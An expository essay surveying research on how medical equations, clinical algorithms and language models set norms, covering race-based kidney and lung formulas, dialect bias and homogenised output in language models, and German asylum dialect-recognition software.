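Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well the kidneys work. An equation converts this level into an estimated filtration rate, and a low rate means poor function. The equation that American researchers introduced in 2009 adjusted for age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their studies had better measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine level.

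The multiplier affected access to kidney transplants. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating time on the waiting list once their estimated rate falls to about 20. Two women of the same age with the same creatinine level might both have a basic estimate of 18. The white woman could start accumulating time, but the Black woman could not, because the multiplier raised her estimate to 20.9 (18 × 1.159).

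In 2021 a national task force recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* (Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan, 2022) estimated that it would move 5.5 million American adults to a different stage of kidney disease. One million Black adults would move to a more severe stage, and 4.5 million adults who are not Black would move to a less severe one. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* found the same pattern in the US military's health system. With no change in anyone's kidneys, the number of Black adults classified as having moderate or worse kidney disease rose from 4,147 to 6,556, while the number among everyone else fell from 27,596 to 19,213.

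To test whether the new equation described those kidneys better, Walther and colleagues checked whether the people it moved had the complications expected at their new stage. Among Black adults moved from the milder to the more serious half of stage 3, 35 per cent had anaemia, against 34 per cent of people whom both equations placed in the more serious half. The result was less favourable for those newly moved into stage 3, of whom 6.6 per cent had anaemia, compared with 15.6 per cent of those already there.

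*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that the change was a mistake because an estimate of 75 meant nearly the same measured function in Black patients and others under the old equation, but means very different levels of function under the new one. Figures published by the new equation's developers partly support this. The old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units for Black patients and 0.5 for others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 for others. The error for Black patients is about the same size as before but now tends to bring treatment forward instead of delaying it, while the gap between the groups has widened. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a late referral is compared with an unnecessary one, the same kind of choice the bank faced over its fraud threshold.

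Besides changing the formula, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant waiting list, required hospitals from 2023 to identify Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates had received a median credit of 1.7 years by June 2025. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* links the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Hospitals could work out the lost time because they had kept the creatinine results and could repeat the calculation with a different formula.

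The same question arose over lung tests, where it has been harder to settle. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the doctor compares the volume of air with the volume expected for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 an international group issued equations that also used race and predicted lower volumes for Black patients. If poverty, polluted air or hard physical work had already damaged the lungs of some of the "healthy" Black volunteers, the equations counted that damage as normal. In 2022 the group issued new equations that in effect average the racial groups together.

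Switching could change the classification of breathing impairment for 12.5 million Americans. The effects do not all run in one direction:

| | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of non-obstructive impairment | up 141% | down 69% |
| Adults whose eligibility for firefighting may change | 754,000 lose it | 1.27 million gain it |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | up $1.1 billion | down $0.5 billion |

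A Black veteran could therefore gain a pension and lose the chance of a job because of the same breathing test. Surgeons shown race-neutral results have also been less willing to recommend lung-cancer operations for Black patients, which may spare some complications and deny others a cure.

The old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital admissions, new disease and deaths almost equally well, so these outcomes don't show which set is right. Both rank people in nearly the same order and differ mainly in where they draw the line between normal and abnormal. Some evidence favours the new line. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, a single-centre study, lung function in Black patients whom only the new equations classified as abnormal changed over time much as it did in Black patients whom both sets classified as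 abnormal.

Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the history of race adjustment is racist but asks whether doctors are ready to ignore physical differences related to ancestry. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, agree that shared genes may explain some of the difference between populations, and conclude that the profession needs to reconsider threshold-based decisions in general. Most American lung specialists seem content with the change. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a survey of mostly academic specialists, only 9 per cent recommended race-specific equations. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, report that researchers have removed race from at least eight clinical algorithms since 2020.

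### When cost stood in for need

Anyone could find the kidney multiplier by reading the equation. But in 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found a large racial disparity in a program that didn't use race at all (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*).

American hospitals used the program to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and easier appointments. It gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward those in the top 3 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' medical records. At that threshold, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

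The program had learned to predict what a patient would cost, which its makers treated as a measure of how much care the patient would need. It predicted cost well, but about $1,800 a year less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor. Patients with poor access to care therefore appeared healthier than they were. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of cost and health, their measure of the bias fell by 84 per cent.

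Later audits also found unequal errors in programs that read medical images, which were trained to predict diagnoses rather than spending. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that chest X-ray classifiers wrongly reported "no finding" more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on public insurance for people with low incomes. Removing race from the input would not solve the problem. *When algorithms infer gender* describes work by Gichoya and colleagues showing that a model can identify a patient's self-reported race from a medical image alone, even a cropped or degraded one. Radiologists cannot do this, so they would not notice if a model's errors depended on race.

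### Language models as diagnosticians

A language model can work from a patient's story as well as from measurements. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested a system on 304 difficult cases from a leading medical journal. The system began with a short description and had to ask questions and order tests, each at a price, before naming the disease. One configuration was right 80 per cent of the time. Experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent, though they had to work without colleagues, books or search engines.

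That is a remarkable result, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. But every patient in those cases had something wrong, so the test could not show how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease. Doctors spend much of their time judging that a symptom, such as a headache, is not a sign of disease.

A second group of studies kept the medical facts constant and changed the description of the patient. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in many versions that differed only in details such as race, income, housing or sexuality. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as wealthy. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender patients six to seven times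 as often as doctors reviewing the cases thought necessary.

More than fifty years after psychiatrists removed homosexuality from their manual, the models still linked it with mental illness. Their training text may have included old psychiatric writing and recent research on the higher rates of depression among gay people, which many researchers attribute to discrimination. A model that learns the association from either source can apply it to a gay patient who has only a sprained ankle. Nobody chose this norm, and there is no manual entry to remove, so a campaign like that of the 1970s would first have to discover that the norm exists.

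The way a patient writes can have a similar effect. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or slang to patients' messages to four language models, without changing the symptoms. The models became about 7 to 9 per cent more likely to tell patients to manage the problem at home. Colourful language had the largest effect. People who are anxious, write informally or write in a second language may therefore receive different advice for the same illness.

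### Depression and dementia in the voice

Other systems analyze speech for signs of illness. Depressed people often speak more slowly and with less variation in pitch, and people with Alzheimer's disease may struggle to find words or lose track of what they are saying. A program can measure these features in a recording and compare them with those in recordings of people who have a diagnosis.

Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool of this kind on adults in the United States and Canada. Using at least 25 seconds of speech, it detected 71 per cent of those with signs of moderate or severe depression and correctly cleared 74 per cent of the others. If a clinic used it on 1,000 patients of whom 100 were depressed, it would flag 71 of them along with about 240 who were not, so fewer than one in four flagged patients would be depressed. This may be acceptable if flagged patients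 then talk to a nurse, but much less so if an employer sees the result.

The tool's definition of depression came from a questionnaire. People rated how often nine problems had troubled them, and a total of 10 out of 27 counted as moderate depression. As with the bank's classifier, the program only worked out which sounds went with a label that people had already defined.

Those sounds and words may not mean the same thing in every group. Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half of them Black and half white. Psychologists had long associated depression with frequent use of "I" and "me". This held for the white participants but not for the Black ones. Models predicted depression poorly in Black participants, whether they were trained on white participants' posts or only on Black participants'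 posts. Adding more data from the neglected group, the usual remedy, would not have been enough. The signs the researchers were looking for may have been missing from the Black participants' posts.

Dementia tests have a similar problem with language. Many of them ask people to describe the same drawing of a kitchen in which a child is stealing biscuits. In 2020, the best programs reached almost 90 per cent accuracy on one small collection of English transcripts. Luz and colleagues (2023) then set the harder task of training a program on English speakers to detect Alzheimer's in Greek speakers. Their own basic system, which used the sound of the voice instead of the words, got about 74 per cent right. That is well above chance, but the test included only 46 people, too few to show whether a program mistakes a regional accent, a stammer or little schooling for the start of dementia.

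### Who sets the medical norm?

*Who decides what is healthy?* (2026), an article in the journal *Health*, asks who sets the standards of health once algorithms classify patients, and how those standards are "constructed and enforced". The answer differs across the cases above. Psychiatrists voted on whether homosexuality was a disorder. A task force changed the kidney equation, and a transplant network enforced the change. A manufacturer decided that cost would represent need. It is hard to name anyone who decided that language models should send gay patients for mental health assessments.

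Even with more data, somebody has to decide who counts as healthy. *Personalized medicine* examines a patent for what its proponents presented as a scientific "metric for wellness", calculated from very large numbers of biological measurements. First, a person "skilled in the art" selects a population to represent health, and may do so partly by how well its members feel. Laboratories make the same kind of choice when they recruit their 120 volunteers, but they take far fewer measurements. Anyone who wanted to dispute the metric would need to know who was in the selected population.

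Private firms may hold more of this information in future. *At the Crossroads of Data Justice and Data Capitalism* (Gross, 2026) describes a new Irish children's hospital where "several large private firms" own and oversee much of the AI. Private ownership can make it harder for doctors and parents to examine the criteria for what counts as a sick child, though ownership alone doesn't give a firm control over those criteria.

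Defenders of medical algorithms can reply that a norm's origin matters less than whether it helps patients. People who learn that their blood sugar is *abnormal* can avoid losing their sight, and the label is not an insult. Algorithms can pass the same kind of test. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those who worked without it, and raised no more false alarms. That is strong evidence, but finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more deaths, since some tumours would never have caused harm.

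*Privilege Under Review* (2026) calls for similar rigour from critics. Some philosophers accuse health AI of "epistemic injustice", which means wronging people by discounting what they know, as when a doctor believes a score over the patient's own account. The article argues that such charges can be self-defeating without evidence that the wrong has occurred. Obermeyer and colleagues met that standard by counting illnesses, and their result was precise enough for the manufacturer to act on.

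Checking a norm against outcomes works only where the outcome does not depend on the norm. A tumour is present or absent whatever the software reports. For the voice tool, the outcome was a questionnaire score, so a closer match would show only that the tool reproduces the questionnaire. Medical spending was a real outcome, but it was misleading because it reflected who could get to a doctor. For the lung equations, good outcome data existed but were not enough to choose between two norms that gave jobs and pensions to different people.

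Researchers also need variation to run such a test. Kleinberg and colleagues could evaluate bail decisions in New York because some judges were stricter than others. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts a doctor's errors, which are specific to that doctor, with a model's, which affect whole subgroups "in every institution running the same model". If every hospital in a country screened for dementia with the same program, and it regularly missed the disease in speakers of one dialect, no hospital nearby would find the patients it missed.

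## Do language models push speech and writing towards a standard?

A dementia test that works well only for speakers of one dialect treats that dialect as the normal way to talk. Schools, armies and census offices did much the same long before software could process speech.

### How French became the language of France

In 1790 Henri Grégoire, a priest and revolutionary deputy, sent out a questionnaire asking how people spoke in each part of France. He reported to the National Convention in June 1794. Out of a population of well over 25 million, he estimated that at least six million people knew no French, about as many could not keep up a conversation in it, and no more than three million spoke it correctly. The rest spoke Breton, Basque, Occitan, German dialects and many local forms of French. Grégoire wanted to wipe out these "patois".

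His reasons were partly democratic. He argued that citizens who could not read the laws could not use their rights or hold office, so power would stay with those who already knew French. Other deputies suspected that priests and royalists were stirring up people who spoke only Breton or Basque.

The Convention had too few teachers to do much about it. In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the historian Eugen Weber cites an official survey of 1863 that listed 8,381 of 37,510 communes as not speaking French. About a quarter of the population lived in them. Of some four million schoolchildren, nearly 450,000 spoke no French, and another 1.5 million could speak or understand it but not write it.

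In the early 1880s, the French government made primary schooling free and compulsory, and teachers taught in French. In some schools in Brittany and the south, a child caught speaking the local language had to carry a token, such as a wooden clog, until another child was caught doing the same. The teacher punished whoever held it at the end of the day. As with Foucault's rifle drill, the standard was set first, and people were then trained to meet it. Conscription then put young men from different regions into the same barracks, where they took orders in French.

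Weber also stresses that roads and railways and jobs, as well as the state, gave families reasons to want French for their children. In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson argued that early printers helped standardise language in pursuit of profit. They could not sell enough books in a single local dialect, so they printed in a few varieties that many people could more or less read. Those varieties gained prestige and became more fixed, though at first nobody had planned it.

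Censuses also put speakers into categories. From 1880 the Austrian census asked people for their language of daily use and accepted one answer from an official list. Yiddish was not on the list, so its speakers had to be counted under another language, such as German or Polish. In Belgium, census answers helped decide which language a commune's officials had to use. People began to answer with that result in mind, and this looping effect led parliament to drop the question in 1961.

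### How a language model comes to favour common forms

A language model can favour a standard without anyone like Grégoire demanding it. The process starts with the training text, most of which comes from the web. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. One reason is that the filters developers use to clean the text remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Speakers of a low-prestige variety may also avoid writing in it online, which leaves less text in that variety for the next model to learn from.

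The developer then splits the text into pieces called tokens. A common method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often. Frequent English words soon become single tokens, while words in a less common language remain split into several. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Customers who pay by the token therefore pay more to use some languages, and the model can process less text in those languages at once. Developers can narrow the gap. When OpenAI changed its method in 2024, one sample sentence in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33.

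During the first stage of training, a language model learns to give a high probability to whatever usually comes next. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects two varieties of Egyptian Arabic. Cairene is the prestigious speech of the capital, and Sa'idi, from Upper Egypt, is the country's second most spoken dialect. The researchers took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi texts and usually changed one feature, such as the future tense marker, to its Cairene equivalent. They also made a version with a meaningless form in the same place, then compared the probabilities that five models gave each version.

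Four of the models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80 per cent of the time, and the fifth did so about half the time. The nonsense version came first in only about 2 per cent of cases for the four and 11 per cent for the fifth. The models had therefore learned that Sa'idi was a possible way to write Arabic, but they usually ranked it below Cairene, even when every other word in the sentence was Sa'idi. Only the model with extra training on Egyptian text gave Egyptian Arabic a higher probability than Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that the Arab countries share, so the ranking depends on what a developer chooses to train on.

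A probability below a half does not stop a model from using a word. But two later steps can make common forms more common still. Suppose that a model has to complete the sentence "After dinner we sat on the ..." and has learned these invented shares from its training text:

| Next word | Share in the training text | After sharpening | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 50% | 68% | 88% |
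| couch | 30% | 25% | 7% |
| settee | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| davenport | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Sharpening happens when the model produces text. The software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At one half, which the table uses, the software squares each probability before rescaling, which favours the words that were already most likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the model writes "sofa" approaches 100 per cent.

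Preference training comes earlier, when the developer trains the model towards answers that human raters, or a program imitating them, have scored highly. In a standard version of the method, the ideal result is to multiply the original probability of each answer by

exp(*r* / *β*)

and rescale. Here *r* is the answer's score, and *β* controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. In the last column, "sofa" scores 1, the other words score 0 and *β* is one half, so the probability of "sofa" grows about 7.4 times before rescaling. None of the raters needs to dislike "settee" for it to fall from about one answer in seven to one in 28. Real raters judge whole answers instead of single words, but the arithmetic is the same.

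Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, cites several studies that link preference training to less varied output, and suggests that the training rewards a recognisable assistant style, with hedging, positivity and recurring words. Preference training may also directly disadvantage some varieties of a language. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research in which the programs that score answers often gave lower scores to texts closer to African American Language.

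These are reasons to expect models to standardise language, but they don't show how much models do so. Researchers have tested whether models assess people differently depending on the variety of a language they use, whether models' answers are too similar to each other, and whether people who use models start to write differently. Each effect could occur without the others, so a model that showed no bias against any dialect could still give every user the same metaphor.

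### Bias against a variety

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts an old experiment from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and say what they think of the speakers. In prompts that never mentioned race, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer as, for example, lazy or intelligent.

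Twelve language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with words such as "dirty", "lazy" and "rude". These associations most closely resembled the oldest of the stereotypes that researchers had recorded among Americans since 1933. But when the prompt explicitly named African Americans, GPT-4 produced "passionate" and "intelligent". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they sentenced to death 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English.

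Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. The training made the openly expressed stereotypes much more positive but had no significant effect on the hidden ones. Raters could see that a remark about black people was offensive, but nobody had asked them to check whether the model treated "I be" and "I am" alike.

Those models are now old, but later studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties and on standard German translations of them. Each model was given one text of each kind and had to assign adjectives to the two writers. A score of 1 meant the model always followed the stereotype, 0 that it showed no pattern, and −1 that it always reversed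 the stereotype. For "uneducated" and its synonyms, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0. When it had to make choices such as which writer should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers, it scored 0.91, meaning about 19 choices in 20 followed the stereotype.

This set-up forces the models to choose, and the dialect was almost the only difference between the writers. Even so, an unbiased model could have distributed the adjectives and jobs evenly. Apparent misspellings don't fully explain the bias either. When Bui and colleagues randomly altered about half the words in standard German texts, the models were still more biased against the real dialects on every trait except friendliness. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same developer. Telling the model that someone wrote in dialect generally increased the bias, whereas in Hofmann and colleagues'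 study naming the group had hidden it. This may be because developers have worked hard on what models write about race, and probably much less on what they write about dialect speakers such as Bavarians.

Dialect bias in language models also depends on whether they rate texts separately or side by side. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three newer models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets in African American and standard English on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, most of the differences were small or moderate. When they rated both together, the gaps generally grew, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 50% larger. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants would be asking for a side-by-side comparison.

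Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training one model to give both tweets in a pair the rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap for about half the traits but widened it for others. The results were less consistent when it rated tweets side by side. The researchers say they chose the standard version's ratings because these were less negative, and that they did not mean to treat standard English as the norm. But the training taught the model to rate speakers of African American English as if they had written in standard English.

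In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on only 15 pairs of sentences. Asked whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "janitor" for 14 of the 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of the 15 in standard English. The pairs were not perfectly matched, since "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", which is also ruder. The researchers call their work exploratory, but it suggests a remedy, because having a second model criticise the first one's answer reduced the bias in all three models.

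The bias has therefore persisted across several generations of models and appears in more than one language. However, none of the later studies tested the strongest models of 2026, and all used hypothetical decisions. They show the results an employer or court could get from a model that ranks people by how they write, but did not measure how many people have lost a job that way.

### Sameness of output

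Besides bias in how models treat other people's language, researchers have studied the text that models produce themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and repeated each request 50 times. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. A similarity of 1 means that two lists match almost completely, and one near 0 means that they have little in common.

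In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to advertise a slim iPhone case, a Chinese model and an American one both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues found two main groups of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

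Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. They found a river in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, along with a pickpocket, a sculptor, a glacier and many rarer images. In answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. Both sets of answers show little variety because most use the river, although they do not form two equal groups.

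Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. But two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about oxygen, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that addressed the same request with plainly different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains, but much less than the original comparison implied. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure for unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

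Neither study includes a human comparison group. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so 80 per cent of human writers might make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write answers, but they suspected that most of the answers came from language models and did not use them as a baseline.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the structure of the answers. This is the best evidence that models are unusually alike, although creativity tests involve a narrow kind of writing and newer models may differ.

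Users can increase the variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar limit. Better prompts made individual ideas more original, but different models still produced similar ideas, with a strong leaning towards digital technology. A company that asks five models for ideas may therefore get fewer different ones than it expects.

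### Change in how people write

The similarity of language models' answers matters more when people use them in their own writing. By late 2024, about 18 per cent of consumer complaints to an American financial regulator and 24 per cent of corporate press releases showed signs of help from a language model, according to figures collected in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026). About 38 per cent of posts on question-and-answer and blogging sites showed such signs, compared with under 3 per cent on the discussion site Reddit.

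In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how AI suggestions change people's writing. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants wrote alone. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from the model GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing one key.

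The average similarity between an Indian and an American piece on the same subject was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Pieces from the same country also became more alike, but by less. To see which group was moving towards the other, the researchers compared people who had suggestions with people in the other country who did not. Suggestions moved Indians' writing closer to the way Americans wrote unaided, and moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing about half as much.

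The difference went beyond vocabulary for food and festivals. A simple program could tell which country an email's writer came from 83 per cent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60 per cent when they had suggestions. Corrected grammar did not explain the drop, since the suggestions affected errors similarly in both countries. Descriptions of Diwali written with AI mentioned lights, sweets and family gatherings, but left out details such as the worship of the goddess Laxmi. The model's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas, and for a favourite food it was pizza or sushi.

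On average, the model supplied 53 per cent of the characters in the Indian pieces and 42 per cent in the American ones. Texts become more alike when their writers take half the words from the same source. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask participants to write again without the suggestions, so the experiment shows that AI changed the texts but not whether it changed the writers' habits. Other experiments have found the same pattern within a single country. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes one in which people who received a model's ideas wrote better individual stories, but the stories were more alike.

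Language models sometimes remove information the reader needs when they polish a message. Chen and Chen asked four small models to polish messages while keeping the meaning. Llama 3.1 turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". After this model's edits, a program that rates hostility kept only 42 per cent of its ability to rank messages correctly. Another model, which changed far fewer words, barely reduced that ability. In a simulation where half the senders used Llama 3.1, a ranking of the most hostile messages found 73 per cent of the hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6 per cent of those who used the model. A sender may well want this, and many readers would prefer the politer message. But a moderator looking for threats, or a charity looking for people in distress, would have less evidence.

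To find words that models overuse in ordinary text, Juzek also took sentences from news sites in 34 languages, gave the first half of each to a version of GPT-4.1 and compared the model's ending with the real one. In 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. The software always chose the most likely next token, which exaggerates common choices, but that setting alone can hardly explain a more than 300-fold difference.

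Juzek then checked whether journalists' use of such words had changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while a comparison group of words became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. However, language models may have written parts of some articles, in which case the figures measure newsrooms' use of the software, and the journalists' own vocabulary may not have changed.

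Speech is a better test of people's habits than writing because nobody can paste text into a conversation. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. After ChatGPT's release, "delve", a word it is known for overusing, became more common in the talks than the trend in other words predicted. However, some speakers may have read from scripts that a model helped to write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a weaker change in unscripted English, and only in some of the words. It points out that these words may already have been spreading, in which case the models picked up an existing trend and perhaps sped it up. Without a comparable population that never had chatbots, word counts cannot show whether chatbots caused the change.

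There is strong evidence that AI makes the texts people write with it more alike, moderate evidence that words typical of AI output are spreading through published writing, and weak evidence that AI has changed how people speak.

### Is this different from print and broadcasting?

Some of the push towards a standard began before language models. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained programs to guess scientists' native languages from their papers in English. The task became gradually harder over three periods, and the largest change came with the spread of neural machine translation, before chatbots. Papers by Chinese speakers, however, remained as easy to identify as before or became easier. But rewriting a paper with a language model removed more traces of the native language than had disappeared over time.

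Broadcasting brought a spoken standard into people's homes. In 1926 the BBC set up a committee to decide how its announcers should pronounce doubtful words. British listeners heard those announcers for decades but mostly kept their own accents. In the United States, the linguist William Labov found that the accents of some large cities were moving further apart in the television age. People seem to pick up an accent mainly from those they talk to, and much less from voices they only hear. This is a good reason to doubt that reading a model's prose will change how anyone speaks, but it applies less to a chatbot that people talk with every day or an autocomplete tool that writes half of their email.

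A language model can also do things that neither a printing press nor a village teacher could. It can translate a form into Occitan and the answers back into French. This would have met part of Grégoire's democratic argument without wiping out anyone's language. Some governments now fund models for minority languages. A small publisher can produce a page in a regional variety for almost nothing, whereas the printers Anderson described needed thousands of buyers. Bui and colleagues note that many German dialect speakers want language tools that work in their dialects.

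The standard is also useful. A researcher from Brazil may be glad to remove traces of Portuguese from a paper if reviewers would hold them against it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, suggestions cut the time Indian participants needed by 35 per cent. French peasants had good reason to want their children to learn French, and people who ask a model to make an email sound more professional usually know how others will judge them. They are adapting to a norm that existed before the model, although each polished email makes unpolished ones a little more noticeable.

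Most of this variety, however, depends on someone asking for it. Agarwal and colleagues' participants could accept or ignore a suggestion, but they could not tell the model to write like someone from Kerala. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that providers could add such instructions themselves, so users would not need to know how to write a good prompt. Until a provider does so, someone who starts to describe a favourite festival will see "Christmas" suggested and have to keep typing to reject it.

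## How do states use language technology to classify and watch people?

Officials in Germany use software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to check where they come from. Asylum seekers therefore have less choice about the software than the people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, who could ignore what theirs suggested.

### Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used a program called DIAS (Dialect Identification Assistance System) for asylum applicants who have no valid passport or whose papers look doubtful. Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* links the program's introduction to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian.

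Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes the procedure. An official dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. The software analyses how the applicant pronounces sounds, how often each sound occurs and how the sentences are built. It compares the results with statistical models of five Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) and of Dari and Farsi, the main forms of Persian in Afghanistan and Iran. The official then receives a list of percentages, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. If the most likely dialect isn't spoken in the place the applicant named, the official can prepare questions about this for the asylum interview.

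The agency built the dialect models partly from its own data and bought the rest, mainly from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. It runs the comparison on Nuance Speech Suite, which is licensed commercial software.

The agency puts the recognition rate at "up to 85%". Government figures collected by Manzotti put it at 80 per cent for Arabic dialects in 2017, 87 per cent in 2023, and 75 per cent for the other languages in 2022. If 900 of 1,000 applicants told the truth about their origin and the software recognised the right dialect 85 per cent of the time, it would contradict 135 truthful applicants and expose at most 100 false claims.

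A single accuracy rate also doesn't show which applicants the errors affect. If three-quarters of applicants came from big cities and the software was right for 95 per cent of them, it could be right for only 55 per cent of everyone else and still have an overall rate of 85 per cent.

The software can mislead even when it identifies a dialect correctly. People around Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, speak a variety close to Iraqi Arabic, so a correct result could make a true account look false. Levantine Arabic is spoken in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, so identifying it does not show which of the three countries a speaker comes from. As Manzotti points out, nationality is a legal status. Speech at best shows where somebody has spent a long time among other speakers.

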